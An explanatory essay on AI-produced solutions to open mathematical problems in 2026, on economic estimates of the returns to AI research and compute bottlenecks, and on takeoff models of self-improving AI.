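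Developers can also train a system by rewarding its successful attempts. This does not limit the system to what people have already done, but it must sometimes succeed before there is anything to reward. If one attempt in a hundred works, a thousand attempts give about ten successes. If one in a billion works, a thousand attempts almost certainly give none, and there is no slope to follow, as in the flat landscapes of Chatterjee and colleagues. Developers can sometimes solve this by starting with easier problems or rewarding partial progress, but both require intermediate problems that lead from what the system can already do to the harder task.

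Gradient descent also finds only a network's weights. Developers first have to choose the kind of network, its size, the data and the measure of error. Back-propagation calculates how to change billions of weights, but usually not how to change these choices. Developers generally have to train a network to find out whether a new design is better. Training can therefore be easy even when finding a better design is hard.

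## Open problems in mathematics: what AI has solved and what it has not

Mathematicians have kept lists of unsolved problems for more than a century and argued about which ones are hardest. When AI systems began to solve these problems in large numbers in 2026, people could compare the results with judgements of difficulty made long before. They can't make the same comparison for neural network training, because nobody can say in advance how hard it will be to find a good set of weights.

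### The release of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 papers on 372 open problems, written by an unreleased model. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on 9.3% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 problems were fully solved and another 27% were solved in special cases. The model therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted.

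OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking time per result, which Leech and colleagues estimate cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, notes that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, attempting the whole list cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,000 to $11,000 for each problem solved or advanced. When OpenAI announced ten earlier results in the summer, at under $2,000 each, Willison (2026) pointed out that it did not say how many other problems it had spent the same money on and failed to solve.

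One of the October papers proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which is about how regularly prime numbers are spaced. The spacing depends on the zeros of the zeta function, the inputs at which it equals zero. The zeros that matter are complex numbers with a real part between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that the real part is always exactly 1/2. Until October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in thin regions at the edges of this range, which narrow as the imaginary part grows. OpenAI's model proved in 199 pages that no zero has a real part above 7/8, so the standard estimate of the number of primes below *x* is off by at most about *x*^(7/8). For *x* = 10^24, there are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes and the error is at most about 10^21, leaving aside smaller factors. The full hypothesis would reduce that to about 10^12.

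A mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) had thought of such a result as "complete science fiction". Another, Frank Calegari, wrote that nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the full hypothesis. So there was an intermediate step toward the full hypothesis where experts had believed there was none. The model reached it partly by making two existing methods compatible, and Leech and colleagues infer that this took far more than the usual three hours.

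A proof of the full hypothesis came 45 days later, on 20 November. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) credits it to Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee who worked with internal Claude models. AIAIAI.FYI's news feed *Math* reports that a computer-checked proof in Lean followed in early December.

### The most discussed problems

OpenAI's list covers one model's results on one set of problems. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 anyone had resolved. There were 32 in the six months to early December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

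Mentions measure how much a problem matters to other mathematicians, which is different from its difficulty. Many papers mention the Riemann hypothesis only because their results depend on it. But when a problem stays famous for decades, many good mathematicians have usually tried and failed to solve it, so the ranking is somewhat related to difficulty.

djbinder found no support for the suspicion that AI mostly finds counterexamples, single cases that disprove a general claim. Some people suspect this because a counterexample can be much easier to check than a general proof, and a machine can try a great many candidates. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share in OpenAI's release was also about a fifth, 78 of 372.

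The solved problems come from many fields. OpenAI's model proved the unique games conjecture, which implies that even approximate answers to many optimization problems are NP-hard to find. It also proved that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof relies on two other new results from the same release. OpenAI had already solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was resolved later in October.

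P versus NP is still open. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) write in *Open No More* that none of the October results brought anyone closer to settling it. In November both Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P differs from NP, but this does not settle P versus NP. In late November the news site Yam News listed three other Millennium problems as open: the "mass gap" half of the Yang–Mills problem, the Hodge conjecture, and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture.

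### Fifty-seven years of matrix multiplication

For most open problems, the record shows only that they were unsolved and then solved. But matrix multiplication has a numerical record going back to 1969, so we can see how fast each approach improved and where it stopped.

A square matrix is a table of numbers with *n* rows and *n* columns. The product of two of them has *n*² entries, and the ordinary method uses *n* multiplications for each entry, or *n*³ in all. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The entries can themselves be matrices, so his method also works on a large matrix cut into four blocks, with each block cut into four, and so on, saving an eighth of the multiplications at every level. For matrices with 1,024 rows there are ten levels, and the number of multiplications falls from 8^10, about 1.07 billion,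 to 7^10, about 282 million. In general, Strassen's method takes about *n*^2.807 steps, because log₂ 7 is about 2.807.

The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of *n* that is enough steps to multiply two large *n* × *n* matrices, ignoring constant factors. It cannot be below 2, because any method has to read every entry and each matrix has *n*² of them. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) list the main records in *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* The last column of the table below gives the factor by which the work grows when *n* doubles.

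| Year | Found by | Exponent | Growth in work when *n* doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary method | 3 | 8.00 |
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.807 | 7.00 |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.376 | 5.19 |
| 2010 | Stothers | 2.3736 | 5.18 |
| 2012 | Vassilevska Williams | 2.37286 | 5.18 |
| 2024 | Alman, Duan and others | 2.37134 | 5.17 |
| August 2026 | Google DeepMind's AI | 2.37118 | 5.17 |
| October 2026 | OpenAI's AI | 2.25 | 4.76 |

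From 1990 to August 2026, researchers lowered the exponent by less than 0.005. In October, a single result from OpenAI's model lowered it by 0.121, about 25 times as much. For matrices with a million rows, ignoring constant factors, the earlier 36 years of work had cut the number of steps by about 6%, and the October result cut the remaining steps by more than four fifths.

More small improvements of the old kind would not have brought the exponent down to 2.25. In 2015 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall had proved that a wide class of refinements of the 1990 method could never bring it below 2.3078. DeepMind's AI was still refining the old method in August, while OpenAI's result came from a different one. At first the exponent of 2.25 held only for matrices of complex numbers, but another project soon extended it to every field, meaning every number system that allows addition,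 subtraction, multiplication and division by anything except zero.

In November OpenAI proved that 2.25 is the optimal exponent for matrix multiplication in one model of computation. *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) states the result for arithmetic circuits, in which each step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers, each a matrix entry or the result of an earlier step. Over any field, such a circuit needs at least *n*^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, so no intelligence, however great, can find one that uses fewer. For matrices with 10,000 rows, the bound is 500 million, whereas the ordinary method uses a trillion.

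The proof does not cover Boolean circuits, which work on the individual bits of the numbers. A method that uses the bits might still be faster, though Gasarch expects the same limit to hold there. He would have believed 2.25 was optimal if nobody had improved on it for about a month, but he had not thought that someone might prove it.

The records up to August wrongly suggested that the limit for the exponent was just below 2.37. The gains had shrunk because one method could yield little more, but a lower exponent was still possible. Theorists who expected an exponent of 2 were also wrong, at least for arithmetic circuits.

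The result on multiplying whole numbers was surprising in the opposite way. In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a method that multiplies two *n*-bit numbers in about *n* log *n* steps, which many people thought was the best possible. OpenAI's model showed that it was not by finding a method that takes about *n* (log *n*)^(1−κ) steps, where κ is 2^−82. Others have since raised κ to about 2^−14.4, or 1/21,000. Even with that value, and assuming equal constant factors, the new method would save 1% of the work only if *n* itself had more than 10^92 digits, so it has brought no practical gain so far.

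### Elliptic curves: further along a known route

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2. One solution is *x* = 3 and *y* = 5, since 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent to the curve at this point meets the curve again at *x* = 129/100 and *y* = 383/1000, which is another solution in fractions. Repeatedly drawing tangents and lines through known points gives infinitely many more. The rank of a curve is the number of independent starting points needed, besides a finite set of special ones, to produce all its fractional solutions in this way. The rank of this curve is 1.

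Curves of high rank are rare. Noam Elkies found one of rank at least 28 in 2006, and the record had risen only to 29 by 2024. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised it to at least 32, as Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). The searches used the technique Elkies pioneered in 2006, which, roughly, starts with a family of curves that all have fairly high rank and looks for members with even higher rank.

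The pace was much faster than before, but the searches extended a known technique, and nobody has reported a jump like the one in matrix multiplication. We also don't know how high a rank this technique can reach. Mathematicians don't know whether there is a highest possible rank, and finding another record curve would not settle the question.

### Reading a success rate below a tenth

One attempt per problem reveals very little about the problems that remain, because the same 9.3% success rate could arise in different ways. Each problem might have a 9.3% chance of being solved at every attempt, regardless of earlier attempts. Ten attempts would then solve 62% of the list, and fifty would solve 99%. Or 9.3% of the problems might be within the model's reach and the rest far beyond it, in which case further attempts would add nothing.

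The truth is probably in between, with the required effort spread over many orders of magnitude. If each tenfold increase in effort solved another 9.3% of the list, a thousandfold increase would bring the total to about 37%. More effort clearly does solve some problems. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, says that the AI took 88 hours to solve its Millennium problem, and the near miss on the Riemann hypothesis also needed more than the standard procedure. Nobody has published the success rate at several levels of effort, which would show how quickly the returns diminish.

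The problems that are hard for AI also seem to differ from those that are hard for people. The 372 problems included 90 from a list of 500 that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics. The model succeeded on at least 18% of those it tried from that list, about twice its overall rate. OpenAI may have achieved the higher rate by putting more effort into famous problems. Famous problems may also be easier for a system that has read the literature, because decades of failed attempts have left many partial results to combine.

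The success rate also depends on the choice of problems in other ways. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%, and a harder list alone could explain the fall. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) points out that anyone can invent unlimited open problems, such as finding a digit of pi so far along that no computer could reach it. Most are either too easy or too far beyond known techniques to teach us anything. Mathematicians' lists draw on the few problems in between, so a success rate on these lists does not apply to mathematical questions in general. Tao also warns that AI is using up the good problems like a non-renewable resource, so the number of famous problems solved each year could fall even if AI keeps getting better.

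Some listed problems were open only because few people had looked at them. Thomas Bloom's website lists problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved", but Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that some had been solved years earlier without the site recording it. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) therefore calls the rate at which people solve problems from existing lists a crude measure of progress.

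Easy checking helps AI more in mathematics than in most fields. If a model has a 1% chance of finding a correct proof on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of finding at least one in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 460. A reliable checker can identify the correct proofs. Without one, somebody has to read many plausible arguments that are nearly all wrong. Developers can also use the checker to reward correct proofs during training. About 42% of the October results came with complete Lean proofs. OpenAI withdrew three of its proofs within days and repaired 14 others. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement matches the problem they meant. For the result on the zeta function, that statement is only nine lines long.

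### Patel's inference to AI research

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast because of these results. Earlier in 2026 he had thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel writes that in 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. A year later they were solving problems that had defeated the best mathematicians for decades. He thinks the same strengths will matter even more in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, and proving conjectures is only part of that, whereas AI companies mainly want methods that work, whether or not anybody can explain them.

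He also argues that many discoveries in AI research are of the kind AI is good at making, which take persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields. One of his examples is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, introduced in 2017. Many researchers had already seen the value of its central idea, attention, which lets a network pass information directly between distant parts of a text. An AI researcher Patel knows thinks they could have put the pieces together two years earlier. The October results give this view some support. The mathematician Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that a construction he had used in his own work appeared in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart".

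However, the transformer is a success chosen with hindsight, and we can't infer from one late discovery how many others remain to be made. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, provides more direct evidence. After three months inside Anthropic, it concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year earlier, and that most of the speed-up probably came from using AI in research.

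Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without being able to do either. This is a good reply as long as people can supply well-defined problems. He grants in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that current models still lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive at work.

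The main weakness of Patel's inference is that mathematics needs almost nothing except thought. A model can write a proof and have a computer check it, whereas an idea for training AI has to be tested in an experiment, and computing time limits how many experiments a company can run. Some experiments are short, though. If a model rewrites a program to run faster, a test can show within seconds whether the output is the same and how much time the new version saves. Patel's comparison with mathematics is most convincing for work of this kind.

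Other experiments give less reliable answers than a proof checker. Suppose one idea in a hundred really improves training, and a small experiment always detects it but also passes 5% of the useless ideas. Out of a hundred ideas, about six will pass, and five of those will be useless. If the errors are random, repeating the experiment on those six will usually eliminate all or nearly all of the useless ones. But repetition does not help when an idea improves small models and fails on large ones, because it will pass the small experiment every time. Detecting that failure requires training a large model, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

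## AI research: how fast further progress gets harder

Slow and costly experiments are one reason AI research may not speed up as much as mathematics has. Another is that researchers tend to make the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. Economists measure how quickly a field gets harder by comparing growth in research effort with growth in results. For AI software, the result is usually efficiency, which doubles when a new training method reaches the same performance with half the computation.

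The parameter *r*, the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input (all research done so far) doubles. Suppose a field has had 1,000 researcher-years of research. If the next 1,000 make its software 2.64 times as efficient, efficiency has doubled 1.4 times (2^1.4 is about 2.64), so *r* is 1.4. The lower *r* is, the faster progress gets harder.

### Harder ideas and faster research

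Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth each researcher produces. Across a range of industries, products and firms, they found that research effort rose substantially while productivity fell sharply. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of computer chip density every two years, which took more than 18 times as many researchers to sustain as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports that productivity fell by about 6.8% a year, halving roughly every ten years.

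In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad gives this pattern as one of several reasons to doubt that self-improving AI would take off. If good ideas become harder to find, each round of improvement takes more effort than the last, and he sees no good reason to expect AI research to be an exception. He also expects bottlenecks, since a process can go no faster than its slowest essential part.

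Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies that feedback could outweigh diminishing returns. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much work as the one before it. With an *r* of 1.4, however, the workforce has grown 2.64-fold, so the doubling takes 76% as long as the previous one. With an *r* of 0.7, the workforce has grown 1.62-fold, and the doubling takes 23% longer. Even though ideas get harder to find, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, provided that research depends only on the number of researchers.

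Moore's law had an *r* of around 5, far above 1. At 6.8% a year, an 18-fold fall in productivity takes about 42 years. In that time chip density doubled some 21 times, while the number of researchers doubled only about four times. Density did not explode, because denser chips did not automatically supply more chip designers. Thorstad is right that ideas usually get harder to find, but to know whether AI research would slow down once AI supplied the researchers, we also need to know *r* for AI software.

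### Estimates for software

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways to estimate *r*. They start from an equation by the economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of *A* = θ × *A*^(−β) × *I*^λ

Here *A* is efficiency, *I* is the current research input and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder improvement gets as efficiency rises, and λ measures how well the work divides among more researchers. The returns to research, *r*, are λ/β. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 29% when research input stays the same. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers raises the growth rate by 62% rather than 100%. These values give an *r* of 1.4. When efficiency and research input have both grown steadily for a long time, *r* is the ratio of their growth rates, and many estimates use this shortcut.

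One case Erdil and his co-authors studied is Stockfish, a frequently updated chess program. They compared versions from 2013 to 2024 to measure how much less computation later ones needed for the same strength of play, and estimated an *r* of about 0.83.

Later estimates for AI are mostly higher. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, gave estimates for computer vision and language models. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought based theirs on computer vision. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compiled these estimates and added one based mainly on the falling cost of running language models. In his baseline, efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold, so *r* is 1.07.

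| Source | Area | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought | Several areas of software | – | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

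Four of the six ranges include values on both sides of 1. The ranges are wide partly because nobody knows whose work to count as research input. For a chess program, the count could include only the few people who work on the leading programs or everyone in the world who studies game-playing software. If efficiency doubles every year, *r* is 1 when the chosen group also doubles every year, but 3 when a broader group takes three years to double. Counting people also leaves out the computing they use for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes both staff and computing. It puts past growth in staff, computing and efficiency at roughly threefold a year each, which gives an *r* of 1.

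A more basic problem is that the data often contain little information about the effect of research. Erdil and colleagues report that in many cases no measure of research input fits the record significantly better than assuming that research effort makes no difference. That assumption is absurd, so being unable to reject it shows how weak the data are.

Greater efficiency alone does not let AI do new kinds of work, so Tadepalli separately estimates how fast AI takes over tasks that only people could do. Tasks that still require people limit total research output, however many AI systems do the rest. He estimates that each doubling of cumulative research raises this limit about 11-fold, with a range of 1.5-fold to about 300-fold. The estimate depends on METR's measurements of the length of software tasks AI can complete, and on an assumption about how research work divides between short and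 long tasks. Even so, he thinks efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle, and its growth rate is the largest source of uncertainty in his results.

### Measured algorithmic progress

People measured progress in software long before language models. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites a 2013 survey by Katja Grace that covered several decades of progress in chess, Go, physics simulation, satisfiability and other areas. It found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, mostly through small improvements. Grace considered these figures optimistic, partly because people notice problems on which progress is fast. For neural networks, Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier fell 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 15 months.

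*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found a faster rate. It analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of roughly 22,000-fold over the whole period. The estimate is highly uncertain, and across the paper's ten best statistical models the halving time could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 17.6 months. Over ten years, that range implies a gain of anywhere from about a hundredfold to an unbelievable 10^24-fold.

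These figures cover pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since found large gains in later stages of training. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year for the whole process, the higher one from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If research input triples every year, these estimates imply *r* values of 1.1 and 2.1.

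Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had produced the gains in pre-training. They replaced a small transformer's modern components with older ones and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most components made less than a twofold difference. All the changes together, including the switch from LSTMs, the type of network that transformers replaced, reduced the computation needed 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold reduction, so the improvements partly duplicate one another.

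They then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extrapolating the trend to the computation used for notable models in 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage. A second change, Chinchilla scaling, corrected how developers divided computation between making a model bigger and training it on more text. It also helped more at large scale, and it contributed a further factor of 3.7. Everything else they counted contributed only a factor of 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, or 11.7 doublings, and the two large changes account for 10.4 of them. On small training runs, the total gain since 2012 may have been only about 20-fold, less than the gain from better hardware over ten years.

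When efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. Gundlach et al. consider a series of ever larger transformers that all include the same extra improvement. Compared with LSTMs, their efficiency rises 63% a year, because the advantage of transformers grows with scale. Compared with ordinary transformers, they are always twice as efficient, so the measured rate of progress is zero. Efficiency relative to LSTMs can therefore keep rising without any new inventions, as long as someone keeps buying more chips.

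The main weakness of this analysis is that it extrapolates far beyond its experiments. The largest model tested had 29 million weights, while the 352-fold figure is for training runs of about 10^22 operations. Few people have looked for the best way to scale up LSTMs, and a better method would shrink the gap. But the two large changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach's team varied the difference in scaling by 25% in either direction. The study also leaves out progress after 2023, including training that rewards models for solving problems.

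### A few large finds or many small ones

If progress has come from many small improvements, that suggests a long slope, where researchers who keep trying modest changes will keep finding some that help. Their past pace is then a reasonable guide to the next few years. If most of the gain came from two finds, the past pace is an average over only two events and a less reliable guide. If finds of that size come at random about twice a decade, there is a 37% chance that none will come in the next five years, even if researchers are as capable as before. Progress would then depend on reaching another slope, and skill at small improvements might not help much with that.

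Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* places more emphasis on incremental work. It says that ideas on the scale of the transformer arrive years apart, and that in between, developers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. This is compatible with the findings of Gundlach and colleagues, because much of that work makes training more stable or larger runs possible, which matters a great deal but doesn't reduce the computation needed for a given level of performance. Such work would bring smaller gains if the number of chips stopped growing.

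Most estimates of *r* come from years when computing power grew quickly, so they may be too high for AI that improves itself on a fixed number of chips. Tadepalli includes a very low estimate of about 9% a year, which counts only gains that don't depend on scale. Combining only that estimate with his figure for staff growth would give an *r* of about 0.1. This is probably too low, since it leaves out gains from better data and all progress after 2023. But the choice of which gains to count can change *r* more than tenfold.

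A discovery that helps mainly at large scale is hard to recognize in a small experiment, where it may look unremarkable or even harmful. A company with many AI researchers but few chips could therefore overlook an advance as important as the transformer.

### Researchers and computing power

How much a shortage of chips would slow research depends on how well extra thinking can make up for it. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily one input can replace another. A taxi company needs one car for each driver working, so extra drivers are useless without extra cars, and the elasticity is 0. If AI research works like this, millions of AI researchers would mostly wait for experiments to finish. If the elasticity is above 1, enough thinking can replace any missing computing power, perhaps because researchers choose better experiments or learn more from small ones. If it is below 1,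 computing power eventually limits progress, however many researchers there are.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from how much computing AI companies used per researcher as computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The elasticity is about 2 if companies respond to a 10% fall in the price of computing relative to wages by using about 20% more computing per researcher, and 0 if they leave the mix unchanged. The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

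In the first version, research depends on the total amount of computing. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, so researchers can readily replace computing. In the second version, research depends on the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest models. The estimate is then −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0, meaning that researchers and computing can't replace each other, just as taxis and drivers can't. The results differ because the largest models grew faster than computing became cheaper. If the price of computing halves while the largest model needs ten times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. Companies that buy more computing may then be paying for larger experiments rather than replacing researchers.

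The second version seems closer to how AI research works, since some ideas succeed in small models and fail in large ones. But its data are worse, because Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing each company used for research. They assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong if it did. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and experiments took the other 90%. The elasticity therefore remains almost completely uncertain after this study.

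In the middle case, where the elasticity is exactly 1, more researchers always help, but each doubling helps less than it would if computing doubled too. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives computing about two thirds of the weight in AI research. Doubling the number of AI researchers then raises the total research input by only 26%, since 2^(1/3) is about 1.26. The effective returns fall to a third of what they would otherwise be, which puts them below 1.

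Even an elasticity below 1 can allow a large speed-up. Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula with an elasticity of about 0.83, under which unlimited superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. The limit falls quickly as the elasticity falls. If labour and computing have equal weight and the elasticity is 0.5, unlimited researchers can only double the pace.

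Better software also reduces the computation each experiment needs, which could ease the shortage. If a company can train a model of today's ability with half the computation, it can run twice as many experiments on such models. This doesn't help if the company uses the savings to build stronger models and has to test its ideas on those. The supply of AI labour may also be growing faster than the supply of computing for experiments. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

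### How much AI speeds up research now

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much AI helps their own researchers. According to Anthropic, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In March 2026 it polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then a new model, as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Technical workers in a METR survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold.

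The gains are largest where a computer can measure success. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Choosing what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen a poor next step, and a Claude model judged whether the AI or the researcher had proposed the better one. Mythos Preview won 64% of these comparisons, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. Because the test includes only moments when people chose badly, it is better evidence of how fast the models are improving than of whether they have better judgement than researchers.

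OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organization used 3.1 workdays of AI agent time for every workday of human time. Each researcher was also running more experiments, though the company had more computing power too. Agents did very little high-level planning, and people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects its overall progress to speed up by less than these figures, partly because computing power limits it. The difference can be large. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it eight times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast.

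Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI's help with research is large enough to sustain itself without more chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Raising the score by one point takes roughly 15% more software efficiency. If *r* is 1, a 15% gain in efficiency takes about 15% more research, so progress accelerates only if each point makes research more than 15% more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8. If productivity rose fourfold in that time, each point added about 9%, since 1.09^16 is about 4.

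So the help was too small, even by an estimate that is probably inflated. But 9% is an average, and Cunningham's team thinks the gain per point has been rising. The threshold also depends on *r*. If *r* is 2, which is within several of the published ranges, about 8% per point would be enough.

AI's growing contribution also makes *r* harder to measure. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Estimates that count only staff leave out the agents' work, so they will increasingly understate research input and overstate *r*. Outsiders cannot easily correct for this. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that evidence about automated AI research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release.

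### Why *r* may change

Every estimate of *r* is based on past improvements. Jones's equation treats *r* as constant, but its value over the next ten doublings of efficiency may differ from its value over the last ten. Even the recent estimates combine data from different periods. Tadepalli compares staff growth since late 2022 with the fall in the cost of running models between April 2024 and November 2025.

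Cunningham and colleagues describe how progress could speed up and then stall. Some improvements have little room to continue. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. AI may also improve only part of the process. Suppose training has two stages that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only the second. Making that stage ten times as cheap cuts the total from $100 million to $55 million. Making it ten times as cheap again saves only another $4.5 million. Someone who measured *r* during the first improvement would greatly overestimate the savings from the second.

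An estimate of the returns to research can also be too low. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a neural network, and no trend from earlier versions would have predicted this. Returns to research on matrix multiplication looked close to zero until a new method appeared in October 2026.

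## Takeoff models: what happens if the easy stretch ends

A takeoff model is a set of equations for how fast AI will improve once it does its own research. The returns to research can change, so a useful model has to cover both how fast AI improves while gains come easily and what happens when they no longer do. The earliest models cover only the period of easy gains.

### Three growth laws

Suppose an AI that works on improving itself has an intelligence of 2 on some scale and at first gains one point a year. Its future depends on how the yearly gain changes as its intelligence, *I*, rises:

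| Yearly gain | *I* after 10 years | *I* after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| log₂ *I* | 39 | 99 |
| *I*/2 | 297 | 44,000 |
| *I*²/4 | infinite after 2 years | – |

With a gain of log₂ *I*, the second decade adds 60 points, not much more than the 37 added in the first. With a gain of *I*/2, growth is exponential and *I* doubles every 17 months. With a gain of *I*²/4, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Something would have to stop this growth before the two years are up, as in Kosoy's example.

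The computer scientist Ed Felten thinks AI may follow the slowest of these laws. In a January 2018 post for Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, he uses computer chess as evidence. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to win 64% of the time. For more than 30 years, the ratings of chess programs rose in almost a straight line, even though computing power and chess algorithms both improved exponentially.

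If designing machines is like playing chess, each doubling of a machine's intelligence adds only a fixed amount to its skill as a designer. The rate of improvement is then proportional to log(*I*), and after a long time *T* the machine's intelligence is roughly proportional to *T* log *T*. Between *T* = 1,000 and *T* = 2,000, this grows 2.2-fold, whereas linear growth would only double it. Felten finds such diminishing returns very plausible, but says nobody can know for sure.

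However, chess ratings are only one way to measure skill. Leaving draws aside, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. So if a program's rating rises linearly, its odds against a fixed opponent rise exponentially. We can't tell from chess which of these scales is right for measuring skill at AI research.

A more serious problem is that Felten's equation leaves out the number of researchers. If AI researchers become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them, even if each one is hardly more skilled. If we applied the logarithmic law to this larger workforce, we would have to believe that a million researchers make progress only twice as fast as a thousand. In the equation economists use, with λ at 0.7, they would be about 126 times as fast.

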